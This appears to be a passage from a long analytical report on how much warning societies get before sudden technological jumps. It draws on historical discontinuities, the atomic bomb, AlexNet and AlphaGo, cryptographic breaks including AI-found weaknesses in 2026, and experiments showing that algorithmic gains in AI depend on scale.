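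The yearly rate is much lower, with each trend having a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years on average. But these jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend.

The sizes of some jumps depend heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. Warships of the period were growing along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead instead of 400.

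A more serious problem for AI is that the study measures jumps in calendar years, which one reader objected makes them almost impossible in fast-moving fields. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a method would need a compute-equivalent gain of nearly 600 billion to count as a ten-year jump. Chess programs were four years ahead of their trend in 2008, which the study correctly does not count as a jump under its own rules. Yet four years would be more than enough to ruin the plans of the developer in the earlier example, whose threshold was 12 months away. The study therefore provides little evidence about jumps of several months, though it is informative about enormous ones.

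The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history of technology, which was not compiled with jumps in mind. He read briefly about each and judged whether it had jumped. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list.

Sempere then guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, which he rounded up to 10%. Excluding printing, the big jumps came after 88 years on average, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. He took this to mean that a technology that jumps at all has roughly a 1% chance of doing so each year, so given the 10% estimate, one picked at random has a 0.1% chance. This matches AI Impacts' yearly figure but only weakly supports it, because he based his one-third guess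 on AI Impacts' results.

An AI Impacts researcher compared the two lists and found that, of the seven technologies that Sempere considered likely big jumps and AI Impacts had also studied, three had passed the stricter tests. Applying that proportion to all 12 of Sempere's likely big jumps would give about 5 in 50 technologies. The researcher also pointed out that an entry such as "robotics" covers many technologies, each with its own chance to jump, so the rate for a single technology should be lower. Sempere went back to his data and found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow entries. This doesn't settle whether narrower technologies jump less often, because the data covers only 50 entries rated by one judge, who admitted that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many.

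For AI, Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a large, robust jump at some point to 30%, and said he had no principled way of arriving at that number. His survey suggests that 32% is much too high for technologies in general, but it is far from enough to forecast any particular one.

### A jump on a graph and a surprise

Another critic of Sempere's survey thought the distinction between smooth and sudden progress was almost useless, because with enough hindsight and archive work one can find a smooth trend behind nearly anything. Some small group was usually tracking a rising metric. The critic wanted to know whether the effects were sudden for the large groups that had to respond to them. The Aztecs, for example, felt the effects of European shipbuilding suddenly, even though it may have improved gradually in Europe.

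Sempere answered that he had not smoothed over jumps in this way. He had counted radar as a jump even though it went through several wartime versions, each slightly better than the last, because it improved fast enough to make German submarines much less effective. But the critic was right that the graph alone doesn't show how much warning people had.

The second Atlantic cable is a clear example of a technology that jumped ahead of its trend without surprising people. The first cable had worked for about a month eight years earlier, and New York had celebrated it with a parade. Cyrus West Field, who promoted the second cable, had spent much of the intervening time seeking funding.

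The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the crossing by liner. Someone who plotted only the speed of ships would have had no warning of this jump, but anyone who followed aircraft would have. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. Aircraft kept getting faster, but this did not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. The *Daily Mail* had offered a prize for the flight before the war, and several teams were preparing to attempt it.

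Grace thinks one could have predicted the missile jump in much the same way. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first rocket with enough range was bound to be much faster than any aircraft. The useful trend to watch was the speed of rockets in the years before they could reach another continent.

The jump in superconducting temperatures came with much less warning. Physicists understood the accepted theory, which dates from 1957, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. The material discovered in 1986 superconducted only slightly above that limit, so on a graph of records it was close to the old trend line and looked unremarkable. It startled people who knew the theory because it was a ceramic, and this gave them about a year's warning before YBCO, which superconducts at a much higher temperature.

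Crude first versions can also provide warning. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, reports that the first version of a new technology nearly always has little practical use. The first transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save its first patient. Later versions tend to improve quickly. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years before 1945, but every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser. Korzekwa puts the chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong at about 50%. The atomic bomb is the clearest exception he knows to the pattern of poor first versions.

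### Who had notice of the atomic bomb

Around 800 AD, gunpowder was half as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1942 the best explosive was 1.85 times as powerful as TNT, so explosives had been doubling in strength about every 600 years. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That was another 11 doublings in three years, or roughly 6,800 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds that other ways of drawing the trend still put the jump at more than 3,000 years of progress.

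Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this is a different kind of suddenness from Yudkowsky's reactor example, which concerns one pile of uranium going from inert to highly reactive, while the graph concerns the history of explosives. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) explains the historical jump on the grounds that nuclear reactions release about 100,000 times as much energy by weight as chemical ones, and that a feeble nuclear bomb was not a practical option. A commenter disputed the second point, since a badly made bomb can fizzle and the United States later built one equal to only 10 tons of TNT. Korzekwa thinks the builders would probably have tested a useless device first if they had not been under the pressure of war and short of material.

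The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, about 12 years before the bomb, and kept it secret because he saw its military use. He patented the idea and later assigned the patent to the British navy. According to *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. Szilárd had years of warning that almost nobody else had.

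That changed when news of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, became public in January 1939. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. Szilárd persuaded Fermi to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team published in March and April. On 29 April the *New York Times* carried an article on possible fission explosions, and German officials met secretly to discuss them the same day. Albert Einstein and Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt in August. Governments therefore had about six years' notice of the bomb, much of it because scientists failed to keep the research secret.

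Later secrecy did keep important evidence from outsiders. In May 1939 a French physicist published an estimate that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most readily, or 13 tons with a suitable casing. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that it would need "something like a pound or two", and they told only the British government. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, so their figure was much too low, but it was far closer than the published one. Someone relying on the published figure could reasonably have thought the weapon impractical.

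Soviet scientists got round some of this secrecy. In 1940 they noticed that the names of leading physicists were disappearing from American journals, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. In September 1941 a spy sent Moscow a summary of the main British report. American scientists learned of its contents at about the same time, because the head of the American programme had filed away the copy the British sent to Washington without showing it to them. The people of Hiroshima had no such notice, and the Allied ultimatum to Japan in July 1945 did not mention a new kind of weapon.

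Someone tracking the cost of explosives would have seen no jump when the atomic bomb arrived. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920, while each additional Fat Man bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, excluding development. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they have already searched hard for small improvements. If so, the smoothest measures may also be poor at revealing a new kind of threat.

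Most of the warning before the atomic bomb came from the work that followed the discovery of fission. Ord separates insight, where a few talented people can make sudden progress, from "grind", which takes money and labour. The insight gave little warning, since Fermi's team had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. During the grind, the American programme spent three years under a badly run committee and another three building an industry that employed 125,000 people at its peak. About two thirds of the money went on construction and only 8% on scientific work. A company with a new AI method may already own the computers to run it, so after a comparable discovery in AI, governments would probably get far less warning than the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the bomb.

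## Sudden advances in computing: image recognition, Go and code-breaking

The history of computing is a closer guide to AI than the history of ships and bombs, because a better algorithm doesn't require a factory. Once someone has written down a faster way to solve a problem, anyone with a suitable computer can use it the same day. This is just convenient in most of computing, but in code-breaking the written method can itself be the dangerous capability.

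### How algorithms usually improve

In the broadest survey of the subject, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. They sorted the algorithms into 113 families, each containing the known methods for one problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in quite new ways. For moderate-sized problems, better algorithms had brought at least as much improvement as better hardware in 30% to 43% of the families.

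The maximum subarray problem shows how large an algorithmic gain can be. The task is to find the stretch of neighbouring numbers with the largest total in a list of *n* numbers, some of them negative. A crude method takes on the order of *n*³ steps and the best one on the order of *n*, so the gain is roughly *n*², or a million-fold for a list of 1,000 numbers and a trillion-fold for a list of a million. By comparison, hardware improved about 30,000-fold over 30 years, according to a talk that the Computing Community Consortium (2024) summarised. The computer scientist Jon Bentley wrote that the statistician Jay Kadane worked out the best method within a minute of hearing about the problem.

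Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) examined performance on practical tasks. It covered logic solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring, mixed integer programming (a kind of planning problem), and some forms of machine learning. Better algorithms had contributed between half as much and about as much as better hardware. The algorithmic improvements were mostly small and formed a fairly smooth curve "on the scale of years".

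The two studies differ partly because they measure different things. Sherry and Thompson track the number of steps an algorithm needs in theory, which changes only when someone finds a new method. Grace's measures also pick up tuning and many minor tricks, which smooth the curve. A curve that looks smooth from year to year can still contain a jump of seven months, which was enough to leave the developer in the earlier example short of time.

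Neither study gives a simple rate of progress for AI. AI Impacts notes that mixed integer programming attracted attention because it had improved so much, so including it may overstate the average rate. Its summary of Grace's report also says that progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up.

### Image recognition

Much of that speed-up came from AlexNet, the program that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs name the objects in photographs. Four things are relevant to warning time in this case and the ones after it: when the idea appeared in print, when its effect became visible, when people put it to use and what specialists had expected.

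The main idea behind AlexNet dated from at least 1989, when Yann LeCun trained convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, to read handwritten digits. By 2012 there were over a million labelled photographs to learn from, and two gaming graphics cards could train a large network in under a week. The improvement became visible that October, when AlexNet, allowed five guesses per photograph, missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Google launched a photo search based on the same approach in May 2013, a little over six months after taking the research out of an academic laboratory.

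Many vision specialists had not expected this. Earlier in 2012 a leading conference had rejected a paper from LeCun's group that reported record results with a neural network, and he wrote to the organisers to protest. But a result from August 2011 could have given specialists 14 months' notice. A convolutional network from a Swiss laboratory, also trained on graphics cards, had misread 0.54% of a set of German traffic signs, compared with 1.16% for people.

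The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. At that pace of 2.4 percentage points a year, reaching AlexNet's 2012 rate of 15.3% would have taken 4.4 years instead of one. AlexNet was therefore a little over three years ahead of the trend, though two competitions are weak evidence of a trend. AI Impacts did not count this as a jump because its minimum was ten years of progress. Even so, if three years of progress arrived at once, a developer that needs nine months to prepare safeguards could fail to have them ready in time.

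Progress also stayed fast after AlexNet. The winning error rate had fallen by about 8.5% between 2010 and 2011. From 2012 to 2015 it fell by an average of 38% a year, to 3.6%. AlexNet was therefore both a sudden jump and the start of a faster trend, and anyone who had allowed only for the jump would still have underestimated later progress.

### Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo also combined methods that specialists already knew. In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom had published a way of choosing moves by sampling many possible continuations. In December 2014 two groups, one including DeepMind researchers, showed that convolutional networks could predict the moves of strong players. One network picked the expert's move 55% of the time and, without looking ahead, beat a well-known free program in 97% of games.

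Ten months later, in October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. DeepMind announced this only in January 2016, when it published its paper. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

In 2014, Rémi Coulom guessed that a program might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap. Lee Sedol expected to lose at most one game to AlphaGo. People who judged AlphaGo by its published games against Fan Hui were judging a version that was five months old, and DeepMind had been improving it since. DeepMind's staff had a better idea of its strength because they could test the current version.

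AlphaGo's jump looks like several years of progress. Grace found that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades, where a stone is a unit of handicap roughly equal to one amateur rank. On DeepMind's own rating scale, AlphaGo running on a single machine was about 960 points above Coulom's program, Crazy Stone. That gap is about four ranks, or four years of progress at one stone a year. A version spread over 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips gained only another 250 points. AI Impacts wanted to know how much of the jump would remain after adjusting for hardware. These figures suggest that much of it would, although the single machine had eight graphics chips and Crazy Stone used none.

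### Two broken codes

In image recognition and Go, someone had to train a network before the new idea had any effect. A new way to break a code may need only one person with a computer to use it, while everyone who relies on the code has to replace it. Two older cases came with very different amounts of warning.

MD5, which Ron Rivest published in 1992, turns any file into a short fingerprint. It is safe for signing documents only if nobody can make two different files with the same fingerprint. In 1996 the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a flaw in one component and advised people to switch to other methods. In August 2004 a Chinese team led by Xiaoyun Wang produced two different messages with the same fingerprint. In December 2008 another team used MD5's weakness to forge the credentials of a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites.

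The practical forgery came 12 years after Dobbertin's warning and four years after the Chinese result. That was ample time to replace MD5, but some certificate authorities were still using it. The company whose certificates the researchers had exploited stopped issuing new ones with MD5 within hours. In 2012 analysts found that spyware called Flame had used a forgery that also relied on MD5 to pass itself off as a Microsoft update.

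SIKE was one of the methods researchers proposed to protect data from quantum computers, which could one day break much of the encryption now in use. Its underlying scheme dates from 2011. On 5 July 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards for civilian cryptography, advanced SIKE to another round of its selection process. On 30 July, two researchers in Belgium, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, posted a paper showing how to break it. Their program broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

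Specialists were astonished. Some had published attacks on altered versions of the scheme since 2017, but none of these worked against SIKE itself. A key part of the mathematics had been in print since 1997, so someone could have noticed the weakness years earlier. The scheme's eleven years without a serious attack turned out to be poor evidence of its strength.

The break harmed almost nobody because SIKE was not yet a standard. NIST liked its small keys but wanted more study, and companies that had tried it on real web traffic had paired it with an established method. These precautions worked even though the break came without warning. Some users of MD5, by contrast, had still not switched away from it after 12 years of warning.

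### AI and code-breaking in 2026

By the summer of 2026 there was public evidence that AI could find new cryptographic attacks. On 28 July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results that its researchers had obtained with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a cut-down form of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Similar partial results had preceded the practical attacks on MD5, so a reader could reasonably have taken these as a reason to prepare.

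The cryptographer Matthew Green argued that if AI was going to become good at code-breaking, this was a good time, because the world was already replacing its old encryption and AI could test the candidate replacements (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all of the hard problems that encryption relies on.

The next public results concerned lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. It is the basis of several of NIST's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models found the results. Anthropic shared them with several outside cryptographers on 16 November and also told the US government before publishing them on 30 November.

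The outside cryptographers, who call themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published their own assessment the same day. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the main result is a quantum algorithm whose running time grows much more slowly than people had believed possible as *n*, the size of one part of the problem, increases. For a problem of fixed rank, the time grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. Ignoring constants, doubling *n* from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies this time by about two million. If the time grew like 2ⁿ, the same doubling would multiply it by 2¹⁰²⁴.

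That claim is about very large problems, whereas NIST's standards keep *n* fixed at 256 and reach higher security in another way. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest of them, which makes it much worse than known attacks that were already infeasible. CIRG nevertheless expected the attack to improve soon. It also mentioned a separate, slight improvement in attacks by ordinary computers, from OpenAI's refutation of a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain problems are. Two different ideas had weakened confidence in the same family of cryptographic methods within a short time.

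Like any early sign, this one is hard to judge. In April 2024 a respected researcher, Yilei Chen, posted what seemed to be a much more damaging quantum attack on lattices, but others found an error in it eight days later. Anthropic's result has held up, but it may still lead to nothing practical. CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could manage, and combine methods that rest on different mathematics.

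### The weaknesses that nobody will describe

A more serious announcement came two days after the lattice papers. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December explained that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

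The companies told the US government first. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot work out how much warning the companies or the government had. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Some internet infrastructure companies also received a briefing. Most owners of computer systems heard about the discovery on 2 December.

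*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA calling the discoveries, together with the existing worry about quantum computers, a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. Both can be true if an attack is possible but expensive, and Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the mixed messages left even security specialists struggling to judge how serious the matter was. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, told *Newsweek* that such a warning was rare and had surprised him (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

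In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) objects to how little the public had learned. He points out that NIST's only statement named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the private findings. Without those details, well-known engineers were guessing, and many of their guesses were about elliptic curves, a common basis for web encryption. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed any of these guesses. An organisation that doesn't know what is weak can't easily decide which of its systems to move first, although naming the weakness could help attackers.

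For some secrets, the warning time may already have run out. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted material now to decrypt it once they are able to. Changing the encryption in 2027 protects messages sent after the change, but not copies made in 2025. A medical record or an informant's name that must stay secret for 20 years needs the new encryption before anyone intercepts it.

### How far the deadlines moved

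Until December, the official deadlines were years away. In June, a presidential order required US agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum digital signatures by 2031, and to complete the transition by 2035 (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). NIST published its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on 27 October. It contained similar dates, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

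The plan lasted 37 days. On 3 December NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the change, and Soghoian reports that the agency also promised a more aggressive timetable soon. Anthropic and OpenAI set the earliest target, the first half of 2027, with a still earlier one for critical systems. The first half of 2027 ends less than seven months after the joint statement. If the companies had been working to the 2030 date, they have brought the change forward by about three years.

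Britain's NCSC still wants the highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse said nobody should treat the date as optional. He also said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. A large web company can change most of its traffic with a software update, but a power station may have to replace equipment. Soghoian fears a repeat of the rush to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and warns that a hurried change could knock out important systems.

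All of these organisations could speed up because a replacement existed. NIST had asked for post-quantum proposals in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. The timing was partly luck, because NIST was preparing for quantum computers, not AI. If somebody had found the same weaknesses in 2016, there would have been no finished standards to move to, and the response time would have included much of those eight years. If AI next finds a practical way to break the lattice standards, defenders will need another replacement.

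CIRG therefore recommends standardising more methods with different foundations, even less efficient ones, and building systems that let engineers swap methods quickly. NCSC gives similar advice in *Cryptographic agility* (2026), reasoning that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. Both measures reduce how much notice defenders need, though neither provides earlier notice of a discovery.

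### How much the cases can tell

The table compares the five cases by the time between the first public sign and the capability itself.

| Advance | First public sign | When the capability existed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Traffic-sign result, August 2011 | October 2012 | 14 months |
| AlphaGo beats a professional | Networks that predict expert moves, December 2014 | October 2015 | 10 months |
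| Forged credentials using MD5 | Flaw in a component, 1996 | December 2008 | 12 years |
| Attack on SIKE | None that affected SIKE itself | July 2022 | None |
| Undisclosed weaknesses of 2026 | Perhaps the HAWK and AES results, July 2026 | Date withheld | Unknown |

The figures look better in hindsight than they were. In 2011 the traffic-sign result was one of many promising ones in machine learning, and most of the others led to nothing comparable. Anyone who prepared for all of them would have wasted much effort.

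The cases also have the same selection problem as AI Impacts' trends, because they are famous largely for having surprised people. Even among four of the 113 families in Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings*, rates of improvement differ by orders of magnitude, so an average based on a few case studies is unlikely to represent the field.

SIKE is only one case, but it is enough to refute the idea that years of expert attention will always bring partial attacks before a complete one. One case is too few to estimate whether a complete attack comes without partial ones for one code in three or one in a hundred.

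Cryptography offers something closer to a full count. NIST accepted 69 proposals into its post-quantum process in 2017. By 2023, according to the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, about half had turned out to be weaker than their designers claimed, including about a third of those NIST picked for the second round. That rate is high, but the process was meant to attract attacks on untried ideas, and many of the failures were partial. Methods that have survived decades of use should fail much less often. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found were in cryptography that protects the internet today, so they are more worrying than another failed candidate would be.

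### Whether discoveries are arriving faster

In August 2026 METR looked for changes of pace across many series of public discoveries. Its note, *How much has discovery accelerated* (2026), finds that the discovery of security flaws sped up sharply and mathematical discovery sped up somewhat, with no clear change in optimisation (making programs and algorithms more efficient). AI agents collected and analysed the data. METR audited their work but warns that errors probably remain.

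The number of flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 in 2026 by 5 August, about 11 times the earlier rate. Firefox had 210 in 2025 and 342 in 2026 by 4 August, and Microsoft's rate rose to about 2.5 times that of 2025. AI systems' growing hacking ability is one likely cause, but people have also spent far more money looking for flaws. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has risen much less. In one company's data, it grew by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of disclosed flaws grew by 45%. Attacks often come months or years after disclosure, so it is too early to be reassured by this slower growth.

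Progress in mathematics is harder to count. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, and people solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In about the first eight months of 2026, people and their AI systems settled two more and half of a third. METR calls such evidence weak because the numbers are small. Its counts also stop before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Faster progress in mathematics matters for warning time because an attack on a code can start as pure mathematics, as the attack on SIKE did.

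METR tracked seven optimisation problems with long public records, including chess programs, file compression and the time needed to train a small language model. AI had contributed to two of the records, but none showed a clear change in the rate of progress. The chess engine Stockfish gained about 50 rating points a year from 2013 to 2026. One leading program for mixed integer programming became only about 1.4 times faster over its last four yearly releases, whereas Grace reported in 2013 that some such programs doubled in speed every year.

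METR found this puzzling, since AI companies have announced several efficiency gains that their own models helped to find. One possible explanation is that the companies keep most such discoveries to themselves. At least one also limits how much its public models will help with building new language models. Seven public series can't settle the question, but they show that an outsider might miss an acceleration. They contained no clear acceleration in August, but in November, after seeing internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

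## Experiments on where gains in AI algorithms come from

Public records show how fast programs improve, but to find out which ideas were responsible, researchers have to retrain a model without them. If progress comes from hundreds of small improvements, one more will bring a dangerous capability forward by only days or weeks. If it comes mostly from a few large ideas, a trend line through past models is a poor guide to when the next large idea will arrive.

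### Gains that depend on scale

A method's compute-equivalent gain can differ between small and large models. Suppose the old method needs *C* calculations to reach a given level of performance, and the new one needs only *C*/*f*(*C*). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as this function *f*. If *f* is 2 at every size, the new method halves the calculations needed for every model, and one small experiment is enough to measure the gain. If *f* is 2 for a small model and 200 for a huge one, the small experiment underestimates the gain at full scale by a factor of 100.

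Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an estimate that Anson Ho and colleagues had published in 2024. Ho's team analysed hundreds of language models and calculated that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a doubling roughly every eight months. They inferred this from how models' performance at a given amount of compute had changed over time, which gave them the total gain but not the ideas behind it.

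### Small changes, tested one at a time

The experiments began with a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The team swapped its modern components for older ones, one at a time, and measured how much extra compute each version needed to reach the same error on unseen text. Using an older form of normalisation, a step that keeps the network's internal values in a manageable range, multiplied the compute needed by 1.87. An older rule for adjusting the parameters multiplied it by 1.67, and an older way of encoding word order by 1.44. Changing the schedule for the size of the adjustments made a difference of less than 5%.

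These gains don't multiply. Multiplying the separate gains implies that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four improvements made to the transformer itself since 2017, multiplying gives 3.55, but the measured figure was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to fitting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car may run worse than a Model T did because its other parts suit a different engine, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes by itself. Forecasts that multiply the gains announced in separate papers will overestimate progress for the same reason.

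The team took estimates from the literature for some other changes that were hard to test: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parts for each piece of text), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. These bring the total for small models to about 76. The estimate the team was trying to explain is 290 times larger.

### Two changes that paid off at scale

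Methods that help more as models grow could account for most of the missing factor. To look for such methods, the team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. Text is partly unpredictable, so some of a language model's error is unavoidable. The avoidable part fell in proportion to *C*^(−0.093) for the transformers and *C*^(−0.067) for the LSTMs.

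The difference between these exponents compounds as compute grows. Increasing an LSTM's compute tenfold improves it only as much as increasing a transformer's compute by a factor of 10^(0.067/0.093), or about 5.2. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by about 1.9. In the experiments, this advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy error target to 29-fold at a harder one. By extrapolation, it was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. The 352-fold figure even assumes that the transformer's developers made a mistake that was common until 2022.

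That mistake concerned how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that, with ten times more compute, the model should be about 5.4 times larger and the text about 1.9 times longer. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that both should grow about threefold. This correction needed no new kind of network. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, it raised efficiency by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ calculations, but 3.7 at the scale of 2023 (about 10²²) and 18 at 10²⁴.

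Changes that help equally at every size contribute another factor of 2.6, bringing the reconstructed total to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% of that total. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. When developers keep scaling up, progress therefore seems to come from a few large improvements rather than the many small ones seen at a fixed scale.

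The evidence for this is too thin to support such precise numbers. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, and the models were thousands of times smaller than today's. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, called an earlier version of the study's extrapolation across five orders of magnitude of compute heroic. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves matched to the experiments at 10¹⁶ calculations, gives totals from 485 to about 36,000. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The two large changes account for most of the total in all of these variations, so the finding that a few ideas dominate is more reliable than the estimate of their size.

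### Large ideas that look modest

The transformer increased effective compute about eightfold when judged by the easier target in these experiments. That is nine months of progress if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. At 2023 scale, the gain was 352-fold, or about 26 months. Developers adopted transformers early and the benefit grew with their budgets, so progress never jumped by 26 months at once. A similar idea that arrived late could produce the kind of jump from unused compute described earlier.

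*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of a method that provides a 3-fold gain today but could provide a 100-fold gain if it were discovered later, when more compute is available. But that growth in compute would also make the method harder to miss. If everyone were still using LSTMs in 2026, even a badly built transformer would beat them so clearly that somebody would soon notice. Forethought also cites two studies that estimate the gain from mixture-of-experts models at 7-fold and 20-fold, rising with scale, whereas Gundlach's team assumed a constant 2-fold gain. If these estimates are right, even more of past progress came from ideas whose benefits are underestimated in small-scale tests.

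The Chinchilla correction went unnoticed for two years for similar reasons. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs. On his account, researchers found it fairly soon after it began to matter. The risk of missing a large idea may therefore be greatest just before the idea becomes important.

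Small tests also produce false alarms. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good in small experiments and disappointing in large ones. Tests at several sizes are much more informative, because a gain that grows with size suggests a larger gain at full scale.

The need to scale up also restores some of the lost warning time. A company has to reserve chips, run a series of larger experiments and train the full model, and each step leaves records that its safety team can monitor. This might take months if the company already has a large cluster running but is new to the method. Outsiders would see much less, since a data centre looks the same whichever method its owner is testing.

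*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives an example of how slowly such an idea can spread. Multi-query attention reduces the memory that a transformer needs while it runs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. It later became an important part of several large models, including Google's PaLM. Josephson's team also took three methods that help at every model size and combined them in a model of 165 million parameters. The gain was about 3.5-fold, far less than the transformer brings at large scale.

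Tom Davidson, whose model of takeoff speeds is described earlier, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also noted that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though few companies run experiments at the frontier. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. If so, the companies with the most compute get the earliest warning of ideas that produce large gains.

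### Whether developers found only what they were looking for

The pattern of past gains might reflect developers' priorities more than the nature of algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept Gundlach's evidence that past gains favoured large scales. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithm quality and *T* is training compute. If *A* is 10 and *T* is 100, doubling *A* doubles capability. Once *A* reaches 100, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows.

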